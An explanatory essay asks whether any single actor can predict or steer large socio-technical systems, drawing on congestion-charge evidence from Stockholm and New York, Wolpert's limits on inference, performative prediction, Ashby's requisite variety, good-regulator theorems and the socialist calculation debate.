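# Can any single actor model or steer a large socio-technical system?

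## What the question asks

A socio-technical system consists of people, institutions and technology that depend on one another, so nobody can understand one part without the others. Examples include a city's traffic, a national economy, a field of research and the artificial intelligence industry. Economists, engineers and historians have argued for about a century, mostly in separate literatures, over whether a single person, company, government or machine could understand such a system well enough to predict or steer it.

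The dispute matters because people assume an answer to it when they make ordinary decisions. A government that tries to plan an economy from one office assumes that the office can know enough. An engineer who resigns from a company in protest assumes that the resignation will change something, while a colleague who stays because they think someone else would do the job anyway assumes that it won't.

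### Actors and systems

An actor is a person, organisation, government or AI system that can make and carry out decisions as one unit. A company with a working chain of command usually qualifies, but the market does not, because nobody decides on its behalf.

The term "socio-technical" arose from research on British coal mines at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London in 1949, as Trist (1981) recalls in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*. The newly nationalised coal industry was mechanising, but productivity had not kept pace, men were leaving for the factories, and absenteeism averaged 20%. Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, returned to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found small groups on a new seam who swapped roles and shifts and largely managed themselves. Their output was high and accidents were rare. In the rest of the pit, "longwall"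 mining had divided the work into single tasks, one per man, which supervisors coordinated.

Trist and Bamforth concluded that neither the machines nor the men's social arrangements alone explained a pit's output. A later comparison in Durham supports them. It involved two coal faces with the same conditions, equipment and kind of workforce, where the men organised the work differently. The self-managing face produced 25% more, with half the accidents, sickness and absence. This is only one comparison, and Trist had a stake in the idea, but the machinery is unlikely to explain the difference because both faces had the same equipment.

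People have since used the term more loosely. Chen and Metcalf complain in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* that official documents on AI often leave it undefined, or use it to mean only that technology and society interact. They use it in a stricter sense, close to Trist's, in which any explanation of what a technology does in the world has to include both the technology and society.

Trist applied the idea of a socio-technical system at three scales: the work group, the whole organisation, and entire industries and societies. Whether something counts as an actor or a system depends partly on the scale. The National Coal Board was a single employer when seen from outside, but inside it was a system whose parts disagreed. The manager responsible for about twenty mines welcomed research on the new seam, but the divisional board above that manager stopped it, fearing that self-managing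 groups would shift power away from management. The board also objected to any mention of the seam in the paper that became the field's starting point, Trist and Bamforth's *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting* (1951). Governments and AI companies also look like single actors from outside and systems from inside.

Modeling a system means representing it well enough to predict what it will do, or what it would do if someone intervened. A person can have one of these abilities without the other. For example, a commuter who has noticed that a bridge jams every weekday at eight can predict the next weekday's queue without knowing how a toll would affect it.

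Steering a system means acting so that it reaches, or stays near, a chosen outcome. This does not always require a full model of the system. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees by measuring the temperature and switching the heating on or off, without a model of the windows or the weather. Engineers call this feedback control. Steering also requires more than having an effect, since many actors change a system in ways they never chose.

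### Three questions that come apart

People who ask whether anyone "controls" an economy or an industry tend to run three questions together:

1. Can one actor predict the system?
2. Can one actor move it to a chosen outcome?
3. Would the outcome differ if that actor were gone?

A yes to one of these does not settle the others, and city traffic is a convenient place to see why.

The question is partly about prediction. How long a driver waits at the bridges into central Stockholm depends on what thousands of other people decide that morning, and the mix of people changes from day to day. According to *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014), around two thirds of the drivers who enter or leave the inner city on a given day do so three days a week or less. A driver can learn that eight o'clock is bad, but nobody in the queue can predict who will be on the bridge on Tuesday or how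 long the queue will last.

The authorities in Stockholm could not predict individual drivers either, but they still reduced traffic. In January 2006 they began charging drivers one to two euros, depending on the hour, at eighteen points around the inner city. Within weeks, traffic across that boundary settled about 22% below its 2005 level. When the trial ended on 31 July, traffic returned almost at once to within 5–10% of its old volume. The charge resumed in August 2007, and traffic fell again to the level of the trial. This is good evidence that the charge reduced traffic, because few other causes, such as fuel prices, would have come and gone on the same dates.

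Nobody told any driver what to do instead. A travel survey suggests that many commuters moved to public transport and people dropped, combined or redirected some of their shopping and leisure trips. The survey did not cover delivery and trade vehicles, but in interviews professional drivers described planning their rounds to cross the boundary less often. The planners did not need to know any of this in advance. In the talk *How to solve traffic jams*, Eliasson adds that when researchers asked drivers whether their travel had changed, most believed they were travelling as before.

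The steering was imprecise, though. The planners had set the charge to cut traffic by 10–15%, and traffic fell by 22%. They succeeded if the chosen outcome was "clearly less traffic", but not if it was the number they wrote down. The council was also not quite a single actor. Stockholm's mayor had promised voters that there would be no tolls, the Green party demanded a trial in return for supporting the national government, and the charge was legally a national tax. After the 2006 election, the former opponents brought the charge back because a majority of the city's voters had backed it in a referendum.

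New York began charging vehicles that enter the southern part of Manhattan in January 2025. MTA's *Less Traffic, Better Transit* (2026), from the transport authority that collects the toll, reports that 27 million fewer vehicles entered in the first year, a reduction of 11%. Those figures imply that nearly 220 million vehicles still entered. A commuter who drives in 250 times a year accounts for roughly one entry in 900,000, so if that commuter stopped driving, the change would be too small to detect in traffic counts.

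Smallness is only part of the reason. Before the charge, traffic into and out of central Stockholm had stayed level for some fifteen years, even though the population grew, traffic elsewhere in the county rose, and employment and fuel prices fluctuated. Eliasson thinks the most likely explanation is that the roads were full. If so, when one driver gave up, another soon took the space, and the amount of road space determined total traffic regardless of who was driving. Scarce road space acted as a structural force, meaning a pressure that comes from actors' positions rather than from who they are.

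The morning of 1 August 2006 showed that removing the charge had a quite different effect from removing a driver. A driver whose lorry breaks down on the bridge at eight o'clock changes how the whole morning goes without having predicted or steered anything.

### What makes such systems hard

A system becomes hard to predict when its parts affect one another in ways that don't average out. The number of parts can't fully explain the difficulty. A litre of air has vastly more molecules than Stockholm has drivers, yet physicists predict its pressure very well because the differences between molecules average out. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) take their definition of a complex system from the economist Herbert Simon. He wrote in 1962 that even for someone who knows the parts of such a system and the laws of their interaction, working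 out how the whole behaves is not trivial.

One result is that effects stop being proportional to causes. An extra car slows nobody on an empty road, but it slows everybody behind it on a nearly full one. That is why a 22% cut in Stockholm's traffic reduced congestion by 30–50%, and why small reductions in New York's traffic produced large gains in speed (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025, *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*). Likewise, when a road is nearly full, a small increase in traffic causes a large loss of speed.

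Feedback means that what a system does affects what it does next. Some feedback dampens change, as when a jammed road discourages drivers, which limits the jam. Other feedback amplifies change, as in Kolt and colleagues' example of a power cut that brings down internet connections, whose loss causes further power cuts. In a large system both kinds occur at once, and it may be hard to tell which will have the larger effect.

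An action's full effect takes time to appear, so an actor who corrects course by watching results is always responding to old ones. In the first weeks of the Stockholm trial, traffic fell by more than the eventual 22%, so an early reading would have overstated the effect. Over the following years drivers became more sensitive to the charge, probably because some ways of adapting, such as changing where one works or shops, take time. A first-year reading would therefore have understated the long-term effect. When problems move faster, delay can remove the chance to act at all. Kolt and colleagues compare AI policy to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best early, when information is poorest.

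People also adapt to an actor's interventions. Stockholm exempted cars that could run on alternative fuels from its congestion charge, and their share of the fleet rose from 3% in 2006 to 15% in 2009. Other incentives contributed, and the city had wanted such cars to spread. But the exemption covered any car able to run on ethanol or biogas, even if its owner filled it with petrol, and the authorities eventually withdrew it. Adaptation also makes models less accurate. Börjesson and Kristoffersson (2017), in *The Swedish Congestion Charges*, found that traffic responded less strongly when Stockholm and Gothenburg raised their charges than when they first introduced them. An analyst who measured the first response correctly and used it to predict the second would have overestimated the effect.

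The last difficulty is that people respond to predictions about themselves, which the molecules in a litre of air do not. If a navigation service announces that a route is clear, drivers switch to it and it fills up. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a film and puts it at the top of the page, the visitor is more likely to watch it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call such forecasts performative. They point out that a forecaster with enough reach can be right either by learning how people behave or by pushing them towards behaviour that is easier to forecast, which is already a form of steering. A forecast that nobody acts on changes nothing, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) seems to go too far in holding that the effect arises whenever a model's prediction concerns people.

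All of this applies to the AI industry, where companies watch one another's releases and text produced by models ends up in the training data of later models. Knowledge is also dispersed, since some facts are known only to people on the spot. Economists have long raised this problem as an objection to central planning.

### Counterfactuals and kinds of evidence

A counterfactual is what would have happened if an actor had been absent or acted differently. Nobody can observe a counterfactual, so every claim that a charge cut traffic, or that a founder made a company, compares what happened with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The answer can depend heavily on the estimation method.

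Stockholm's traffic in 2009 was 18.2% below its 2005 level. Cars, jobs and prices had also changed by then, and with those factors held constant, the estimated reduction was 21.9%. Eliasson warns that such detailed comparisons become less meaningful over time, because it gets harder to say what Stockholm would have been like without congestion charges.

Isolating the toll's effect is even harder in New York because the toll affects nearly every traveller in the region directly or indirectly, leaving no untouched group for comparison, according to *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* (2026). MTA's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) compares speeds with the year before and finds a gain of 4.6%. Cook and colleagues find a gain of 11% using a synthetic control, which estimates speeds in New York without the toll from data on places that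 don't have it. The different comparisons may not explain the whole gap, since the two studies also measure somewhat different roads. Still, readers need to know what each figure is compared with to understand what it shows about the toll.

Imagining an actor's removal also requires choosing whether another actor takes its place. With the driver gone, the space on the bridge could stay empty or the next car could fill it. The second version is usually the realistic one. It also allows for overdetermination, in which several causes would each have been enough to produce the outcome, so removing one doesn't prevent it.

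Different kinds of evidence bear on the three questions. A mathematical proof can rule out prediction or control for every actor if the real system meets the proof's assumptions, and much of the argument is about whether it does. Forecasting contests test prediction directly by having many people or programs answer the same question and later checking who was right. A high score does not show whether the winner could have changed the outcome.

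The laboratory gives the cleanest test of steering, because an experimenter can restart the same simulated economy or fishery with someone else in charge. But the simulated system is much smaller than a real one, and its rules usually stay fixed. Researchers can seldom repeat an experiment in a real city or industry, though they were able to in Stockholm.

Researchers test whether an actor's absence matters by studying cases where the actor was removed almost by chance, such as a leader's sudden death. Cases where rivals push a leader out during a crisis are poor evidence, because things were likely to change anyway. Case histories of single companies or governments can record what people knew and why they acted, and sometimes show a replacement stepping in. They are weakest at showing what would have happened without the actor, because each history happened only once and the people who tell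 it often have a stake in how important their own part seems.

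## Mathematical limits on prediction and control from inside a system

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could therefore know both the past and the future. That intellect observes the world from outside, whereas a ministry that forecasts an economy is part of that economy, as are its computers. Some mathematical limits on prediction follow simply from being inside the system. Other limits concern control, and arise when a controller has too few responses or too little contact with the system's parts. Most of the proofs take only a few lines, so the debate is mainly about whether a real economy or industry meets their assumptions.

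### Two forecasters that cannot both be right

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) reduces a forecaster to a setup, which fixes the question it will answer, and a yes-or-no answer. Anything with these two features is an "inference device", whether it is a person, a computer or an institute that includes both. A device infers a fact about the world if, for each value the fact could take, some setup guarantees a correct answer to "Is this the value?" A device can meet this definition even if its answers are correct only by accident, which makes an impossibility result about such devices stronger.

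Suppose two airlines, North and South, each have a computer that outputs yes or no every morning. North's engineers set theirs to predict whether South's will output yes, and South's engineers set theirs to predict whether North's will output no. North's computer is right only if the two outputs match, and South's is right only if they differ, so at least one of them must be wrong.

Wolpert's theorem shows that no two devices can infer each other if people can set them up independently. Suppose one device, North, is set to predict whether the other, South, will answer yes, while South is set to predict whether North will answer no. With yes as +1 and no as −1, let *a* be North's answer and *b* be South's. North is correct only if *a* = *b*, and South is correct only if *b* = −*a*. They can't both be correct, because *a* would have to equal −*a*. This contradiction requires both settings to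 occur together, which independence guarantees is possible. If choosing one setting restricts the other, the devices are partly one machine, and mutual prediction becomes possible.

The proof does not depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or slow computers, and would hold even in a finite, deterministic universe. A single device also cannot correctly answer whether its own answer will be no. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, argues that adding a second device for the questions that defeat the first, and an overseer to choose between them, does not remove this limit, because the whole assembly counts as one device. The limits also cover devices that control a physical variable, because they have the same structure.

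The theorem rules out guaranteed accuracy but not good probabilistic forecasting. If South's engineers choose the contrary setting on one morning in a hundred, North can still forecast correctly on the other ninety-nine, so the theorem itself barely limits a forecaster who only needs to be right most of the time. Wolpert's separate result about devices that sometimes err concerns the product of the two devices' error probabilities.

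The theorem also doesn't rule out a single superior forecaster. Among any number of independent devices, one can infer all the others, as long as no second device does so too. A proof that no actor could ever predict an economy would therefore need a different argument. In practice, though, such a forecaster would need to keep its forecasts from anyone with a reason to make them false.

### Forecasts that change their object

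Governments can seldom keep their forecasts secret, and most of their policies work only if people know about them. *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), by the economist Robert Lucas, explains why this makes the effects of a new policy hard to predict. Economists at the time fitted equations to past data and used them to compare untried policies. Lucas objected that the equations described how people behaved under the old policy. People decide partly on the basis of what they expect the government to do, so a new policy changes the equations that its designers relied on.

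The usual example is the Phillips curve, a pattern in which years of higher inflation had lower unemployment. A government could take this to mean that accepting some inflation would create jobs. But once workers and firms expect the inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs fade. A similar failure occurred on a smaller scale in Stockholm, where drivers responded less to a rise in the congestion charge than to its introduction.

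According to the Lucas critique, a pattern in past behaviour may not hold once policymakers try to exploit it. This does not imply that the effects of policy are unpredictable. Lucas's remedy was to model the goals and constraints behind people's behaviour, which a new policy may not change. How much a given policy shifts behaviour has to be measured, and if the shift is small, the old equation may still be accurate enough.

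In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, held that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would cause activity that invalidated it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, answered that a public forecast can change what people do and still come true.

Suppose that each morning a navigation service publishes a forecast of how full a bridge will be at eight o'clock, as a percentage of its capacity. If the forecast is 0, enough drivers use the bridge to fill 80% of it. Each extra point in the forecast puts off enough drivers to lower the outcome by half a point, so the outcome is 80 minus half the forecast. A forecast of 80 produces 40, and a forecast of 40 produces 60, so both are wrong. But a forecast *f* comes true, even after drivers react to it, if *f* = 80 − *f*/2, which gives *f* ≈ 53.3.

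The argument does not depend on the example's formula. Suppose the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 100. At a forecast of 0 the outcome cannot be lower than the forecast, and at 100 it cannot be higher. If the outcome changes with the forecast without jumps, some forecast in that range must equal the outcome it produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that for a single quantity this is just the intermediate value theorem from school calculus. Grunberg and Modigliani used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which handles several quantities at once, and Herbert Simon published a similar argument about election forecasts in the same year.

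The proof shows that a self-consistent forecast exists, but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster would have to know the entire response, including how far people believe the forecast, and might never learn it. Trial and error sometimes finds the forecast. A service that begins at 0 and each day publishes the previous day's outcome will announce 80, 40, 60, 50 and 55, with the error halving every time. If drivers reacted three times as strongly, 53.3 could still be the correct forecast, but the same procedure would move away from it, with each error 1.5 times the last. Similarly, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that when companies keep retraining a model on data its earlier versions have influenced, the process settles down if the population's response is weak enough.

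The smoothness assumption is also open to doubt. Suppose drivers fill 80% of the bridge whenever the forecast is 50% or less, and 20% whenever it is higher. Then no forecast comes true. South's contrary computer is the extreme case, because there is no value between yes and no. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some scholars think people's reactions are rarely continuous and conclude that the 1954 result hardly ever applies.

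Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, handles the jumps by letting the forecaster randomise. The service could toss a coin each morning to decide whether to publish 50 or 50.1. The bridge would then be 80% full on half the mornings and 20% full on the rest, so the average forecast and the average outcome would both be about 50. Perdomo proves that by publishing forecasts and observing the outcomes, a forecaster can always find predictions that are right on average and pass much more demanding tests. But in the example the service is wrong by about 30 points every morning. Perdomo shows more generally that predictions can pass a wide range of such tests and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. The method also needs many repetitions of a similar event, which a finance ministry facing a crisis does not have, unlike a video site.

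Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in some economic models a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. This can happen even in an otherwise well-behaved economy.

The effect of a public forecast depends largely on whether people want to avoid the crowd or join it. Palacio-Vera calls the first group "hermits" and the second "trackers". Drivers choosing a route are hermits. In Palacio-Vera's model, hermits revise their expectations after each mistake, so a forecaster does not need to know how far people believe the forecast. Depositors who rush to a bank because others are rushing are trackers. If they fully believe an announcement that the bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, while a believed announcement that it is safe keeps it open. A public forecast can therefore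 be correct even when no correct private one was available. Its accuracy is poor evidence that the forecaster understood the bank, because the announcement itself caused the outcome.

### Too few responses

A controller may know exactly what will happen and still lack a suitable response. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, stated this as a law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

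Suppose a river arrives each morning at one of eight heights, from 11 to 18 decimetres, and a sluice keeper wants it to leave at the same height every day. The keeper can only keep the sluice shut or open it, which lowers the river by 4 decimetres. The best plan is to keep it shut when the river arrives at 11 to 14 and open it at 15 to 18. The river then leaves at one of four heights, from 11 to 14.

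No plan can do better. With eight arriving heights and two responses, at least one response must be used for four or more heights. Under either response, different arriving heights produce different outgoing heights, so at least four outcomes remain. In general, the number of outcomes cannot fall below the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Ashby called the number of distinguishable possibilities "variety". His law of requisite variety states that only variety in the controller's responses can destroy variety in the disturbances.

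The division is valid only if no outcome appears twice in the same column of a table that has a row for each disturbance, a column for each response and the resulting outcome in each cell. If each outcome can appear twice in a column, the minimum for eight disturbances and two responses drops from four to two. A weir that caps the river at 14 decimetres causes such repeats, because water arriving at several different heights leaves at 14 without the keeper doing anything.

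Like a weir, people in a society absorb many disturbances without direction from the top. Commuters in Stockholm rearranged their own trips, and self-managing miners in South Yorkshire swapped roles without waiting for a supervisor. Whoever is in charge of such a system therefore has to deal with only some of the disturbances that occur. Keeping an outcome within a range is also far less demanding than controlling it exactly. A keeper who only has to keep the river below 15 decimetres succeeds every morning with two responses.

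Critics call the law a tautology, and its mathematics does amount to counting. This doesn't make the law false, but nothing about a particular government or company follows from the law alone. The table contains the facts about how many disturbances there are, which responses are really available, and whether the system absorbs some disturbances by itself. Someone has to fill it in before the outcome is known. People who wait until a controller has failed and then say it lacked variety have explained nothing, because they would have said the opposite if it had succeeded.

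The limit is also separate from Hayek's argument that the facts a planner needs are scattered among the people on the spot. A planner who collected them all would still be limited to the available responses. Having enough responses does not guarantee control, however. The keeper must also notice which height has occurred and know which response suits it, which raises the question of whether a controller needs a model.

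### Does a controller need a model?

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) proves a much weaker theorem than its title suggests. Conant and Ashby thought they had proved the claim in the title, and people often cite it as though it settled the matter.

Conant and Ashby consider a system, a regulator that takes an action, and an outcome that depends on the system's state and the action. They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is zero if the same outcome always occurs and grows as outcomes become more spread out. An optimal regulator minimizes this entropy. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action when the system is in the same state.

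The proof starts with a regulator that breaks this rule by sometimes producing outcome A and sometimes outcome B in the same state. If it instead always produced whichever of the two is already more common overall, the outcomes would become more concentrated and their entropy would fall, so the original regulator cannot have been optimal. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state. It could still choose at random between actions that lead to the same outcome, but this adds unnecessary complexity, so the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in a given state.

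This result is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. Conant and Ashby remark that some optimal regulators are not models, and dismiss these as needlessly complex. Their measure of success does not depend on whether the outcome is good, so a heater that always holds a nursery at 60 degrees counts as optimal. Their definition of "model" is also so weak that it covers regulators few people would say contain a model of anything. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, observe that the function could be constant, with the regulator doing the same thing in every state.

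An ordinary thermostat doesn't fit Conant and Ashby's proof. The regulator in the proof measures the state of the system and acts before the outcome occurs, whereas a thermostat measures only the outcome, the room's temperature, and corrects it afterwards. Conant and Ashby claimed that their theory covers this kind of control too, and one can defend this claim by treating the last minute's temperature as the present state. But the "model" is then just the rule "below 20 degrees, switch on", and the thermostat is still not optimal in their sense, because the temperature has to drift before the thermostat responds.

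*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) begins by dropping the assumption that the regulator sees the system's state directly, and instead gives it only evidence about the state. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it calculated the probability of each state from that evidence and chose its action using only those probabilities. It might not actually calculate them, since it could get the same results in some other way.

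Wentworth then adds conditions that force the regulator to have a real model. The regulator receives some information early and more later, and has to store what it will need. It must store as little as possible while still making optimal decisions. The later information determines which of many tasks it faces, and the tasks vary so much that any difference in the probabilities could matter for at least one of them. Under these conditions, the regulator must store exactly the probabilities of the system's states, in some encoding. This is a better theorem, but it applies to a regulator that performs a wide range of tasks perfectly, and no government does.

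By contrast, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, count a regulator as good if, from some starting point, it keeps the situation within an acceptable set forever. This is a weak requirement, and a thermostat that holds a room between 19 and 25 degrees meets it. They prove that an observer can always describe such a regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings, which it updates consistently as information comes in. The beliefs are part of the observer's description and may be trivial. A doorstop also qualifies, since an observer can describe it as having a single unchanging belief that the door is somewhere acceptable. A detective who eliminates suspects one by one has less trivial beliefs. The repaired theorem covers every good regulator, but it no longer implies that an engineer must build a model first.

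Feedback can therefore do part of what a model does. Conant and Ashby call correction after the event "primitive and demonstrably inferior", and give the example of a cow. If a cow relied only on its blood temperature, it would have to cool down before it produced more heat. Instead, its skin senses a cold wind and its body starts warming at once. Acting on the cause is better if one can detect it and knows roughly what it will do, and that knowledge is a kind of model. The thermostat needs no such knowledge, but is less accurate. Control engineers have a precise result about this trade-off between accuracy and knowledge, called the internal model principle. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, regards it as the rigorous version of what Conant and Ashby were after. In a linear system, a controller can cancel a disturbance completely and robustly only if it contains a copy of whatever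 generates the disturbance. To remove every trace of a daily temperature cycle, a controller must contain a daily cycle itself.

Ruffini extends the idea beyond linear systems by comparing the lengths of the shortest computer programs that reproduce the system's output with and without the regulator. The more the regulator shortens the program, the less likely it is that the regulator and the world share no information. An explanation in which they share fewer bits than the regulator removes from the program becomes roughly half as likely with each bit of the shortfall. Large and sustained success is therefore evidence of some kind of model, but the shared information need not resemble a map or a set of equations.

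Even a thermostat depends on its designer knowing that heating makes the room warmer. If someone wired it to a cooler by mistake, it would respond to a cold room by making it colder. In an economy, people may disagree about the direction of an effect as well as its size. Feedback also requires a measurable outcome and errors small enough to survive while the correction takes hold. Long delays make this harder, and feedback comes too late for errors that can't be reversed.

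Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that can competently handle many goals, each taking several steps, must have estimates of the probabilities in its environment. Their proof repeatedly offers the agent a choice between two goals. A competent agent pursues the one it is more likely to achieve, so each choice reveals something about those probabilities, and enough choices reveal them all. For an event with a 50% chance, an agent that does as well as possible on goals with up to 51 steps must have an estimate within 10 percentage points of the true value. With 5,001 steps, the margin shrinks to 1 point. An agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action needs no such estimate.

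The theorem assumes that the agent can fully observe its environment and that the environment's rules stay the same, and Richens and colleagues expect realistic settings to be harder still. They conclude that no agent can be reliably good at long sequences of goals in a domain whose workings it cannot learn. A crude model is enough for a central bank that corrects inflation a little at a time, but not for an actor that wants to lead a society through a long series of chosen stages, unless that actor stops to learn at each stage.

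### How many parts must someone drive?

Even an actor with a good model of a system has to act on it through particular parts. In *Controllability of complex networks*, Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011) ask how many nodes of a network an outsider must drive directly to move the whole network from any state to any other. They assume linear dynamics, in which each node changes in proportion to the states of the nodes that point to it. Their method is "structural" because it uses only the pattern of links, and its answer holds for almost any link strengths.

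The rule is to select as many links as possible so that no two start at the same node or end at the same node. Every node that has no selected link pointing to it needs its own signal, and if there are no such nodes, one signal is enough. In a chain where Ann influences Bob and Bob influences Carol, an outsider needs to drive only Ann. If Ann influences Bob, Carol and Dan directly, only one of those three links can be selected, so the outsider must drive Ann and two of the others. Driving Ann alone would push the other three in fixed proportion, so the outsider could not move Bob without moving Carol.

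Liu and colleagues applied the rule to real networks and found that networks of genes regulating one another required direct control of about 80% of the nodes. Several social networks, with links such as who trusts or consults whom, required direct control of some of the smallest shares of nodes. The researchers suggested that a few individuals could in principle control such a group. They also found that the nodes an outsider has to control directly tend not to be the best-connected ones.

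These figures are a poor guide to steering a society. Cowan and colleagues (2012), in *Nodal Dynamics, Not Degree Distributions, Determine the Structural Controllability of Complex Networks*, pointed out that the counts depend on treating nodes as having no dynamics of their own. If Bob, Carol and Dan each drift back to their old habits at a different speed, a carefully timed signal through Ann can send them to different places after all. With that change, a single signal is enough to control any network. Because an assumption about individual behaviour can change the answer from 80% of the nodes to one signal, the pattern of links alone cannot determine how much outside control a network needs.

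A network that is controllable in theory may still be impossible to control in practice. Sun and Motter (2013) found in *Controllability Transition and Nonlocality in Network Control* that with too few inputs, numerical methods fail to calculate the right signals, and that moving between two nearby states can require a long detour. For a society, the detour might run through states that nobody would accept, such as very high unemployment.

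People, unlike the nodes in these equations, also notice when someone is steering them. They can drop contacts, form new ones or do the opposite of what the signal was meant to achieve, which changes the network while the controller is using it. The test also requires the power to put every node in any state, which is more than most actors want and more than Stockholm's council needed to cut traffic.

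## Central planning, dispersed knowledge and AI

Planning a whole economy is about the largest steering task there is. The government has to decide how much steel, bread and cloth the country will make, and which mills and bakeries will make them. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that no government could do this rationally. Economists have disagreed about it ever since, in what they call the socialist calculation debate. AI has renewed interest in the debate because part of the case against planning depends on how much information one office can collect and process.

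### Prices for things nobody sells

Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, accepted that people in a socialist country would still trade consumer goods. If they swapped one cigar for five cigarettes, cigars would have a price, and the authorities would have to respect it when handing out rations. But he argued that because the community would own every mine, machine and railway, nobody would buy or sell them, so they would have no price in money. A planner choosing between a steel bridge and a stone one could list the materials and hours of labour each requires, but could not add them up to find out which costs the country more.

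In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936), the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could supply the missing prices by trial and error. The board announces a price for every input. Each factory manager picks the cheapest method at those prices and expands output until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for. The board raises the price of steel when there is a shortage and lowers it when there is a glut. This is feedback control, so the board only has to detect shortages and gluts and doesn't need a model of the steel industry.

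Lange assumed that these corrections would settle. They might not, for the same reason that a navigation service can keep making wrong forecasts when drivers react to them too strongly. Markets can have the same problem. In a 1967 essay, Lange pointed to "cobweb" cycles, in which a high price one year leads producers to supply too much the next.

The managers are a bigger difficulty. Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian economist, asked what would make them look for the cheapest method, or stop them from cheating. Jacek Kochanowicz, who summarises the exchange in an introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises, adds that the board would need an army of controllers to compare each manager's choice with methods nobody had tried.

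### The man on the spot

Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) then made a more general argument about where knowledge is held. Experts may well hold most of a society's scientific knowledge, and a government can gather experts in one place. But an economy also depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One person knows of a machine that stands idle on Thursdays. A shipper earns a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. These facts are useful only to someone who can act on them quickly, because they may be false by next week.

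Hayek argued that statistics cannot convey local facts to a central office, because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in location and quality. A ministry may know that the country has 4,000 lathes, but a factory manager who needs one by Friday has to know which nearby lathe is working and free. Hayek concluded that such decisions have to be left to the "man on the spot".

But that person knows too little about conditions elsewhere, and Hayek thought prices made up for this. If a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price of tin rises, and thousands of firms use less of it or switch to something else, though hardly any of them need to know what happened.

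Prices do this only for things that somebody owns and sells. Nobody sold the space on Stockholm's bridges, so the congestion charge supplied the missing price, much as Lange's board would have done. The charge was also consistent with Hayek's point, since the council never needed to know about the drivers' errands. An authority can therefore use a price to steer behavior where it could not have issued sensible orders.

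### What computers change

The case against central planning contains three separate objections, and people who ask whether AI defeats it often have only one in mind.

The computation objection is that the calculation is too large to carry out. Suppose a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal to make, and a tonne of coal uses up a tenth of a tonne of steel. A planner who wants to deliver 95 tonnes of steel has to order 100, because making 100 tonnes takes 50 tonnes of coal, and producing that coal uses up 5 tonnes of steel. With two products this is school algebra. Planning every product in a country means solving an enormous set of equations, and in the 1930s Hayek and the British economist Lionel Robbins held that nobody could do this in practice. In 1967 Lange answered "so what's the trouble?", saying a computer would solve the equations in under a second.

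Lange was largely right on this point, since the size of the calculation is no longer the main obstacle. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) ran equations of this kind for 2,600 interlinked sectors, and ninety rounds of calculation took less than a hundredth of a second. A real economy, however, has millions of products, and its production methods change during the calculation. Lange also conceded that some processes might be too complex for any machine.

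The collection objection is that the planner cannot get the numbers to put into the equations. For example, somebody has to report how much coal it takes to make a tonne of steel. The foreman knows the true figure, which depends on this month's ore, but may have trouble putting that knowledge into words. The foreman's manager may also prefer to report a higher figure, to keep some coal spare. Faster computers help with neither problem, since processing a false report more quickly does not correct it. Sensors, electronic tills and AI that learns from records of skilled people at work help with the first problem, but the second remains.

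The discovery objection is that some of the numbers a planner would need don't exist until people trade. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, illustrates this with an example from the economist Lynne Kiesling. Most people can't say, out of the blue, what they would pay for a can of grapefruit-flavoured sparkling water. They work it out when they have to choose between a $1.99 can and a free fountain at the airport, or when they have just walked five miles on a hot day. No survey could have collected the figure beforehand. Davidson says the same of business opportunities, which nobody can report until someone notices them.

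Computing power cannot retrieve facts that don't exist yet. A planner could create some of these facts by putting cans in a state shop and seeing who buys them, and Lange's scheme kept a free market in consumer goods. The objection is much stronger for new products and untried methods. Finding out whether a new kind of engine is worth building requires somebody to risk steel on it while others remain free to bet on a different engine. A central AI could in principle run many such experiments at once, but its plan would look more like a market the more freely it let them compete for resources.

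### A headquarters and two managers

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, address the collection objection with a mathematical model of who should own which assets. The model has a headquarters and two local managers, each with one asset. One of their examples is a café franchise.

The three parties first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then makes an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they earn money together and divide it. Each party bears the full burden of its effort but receives only part of what that effort earns, so each tends to do too little. Ownership matters because it changes what each party could earn if the others walked away, and therefore the share each can expect.

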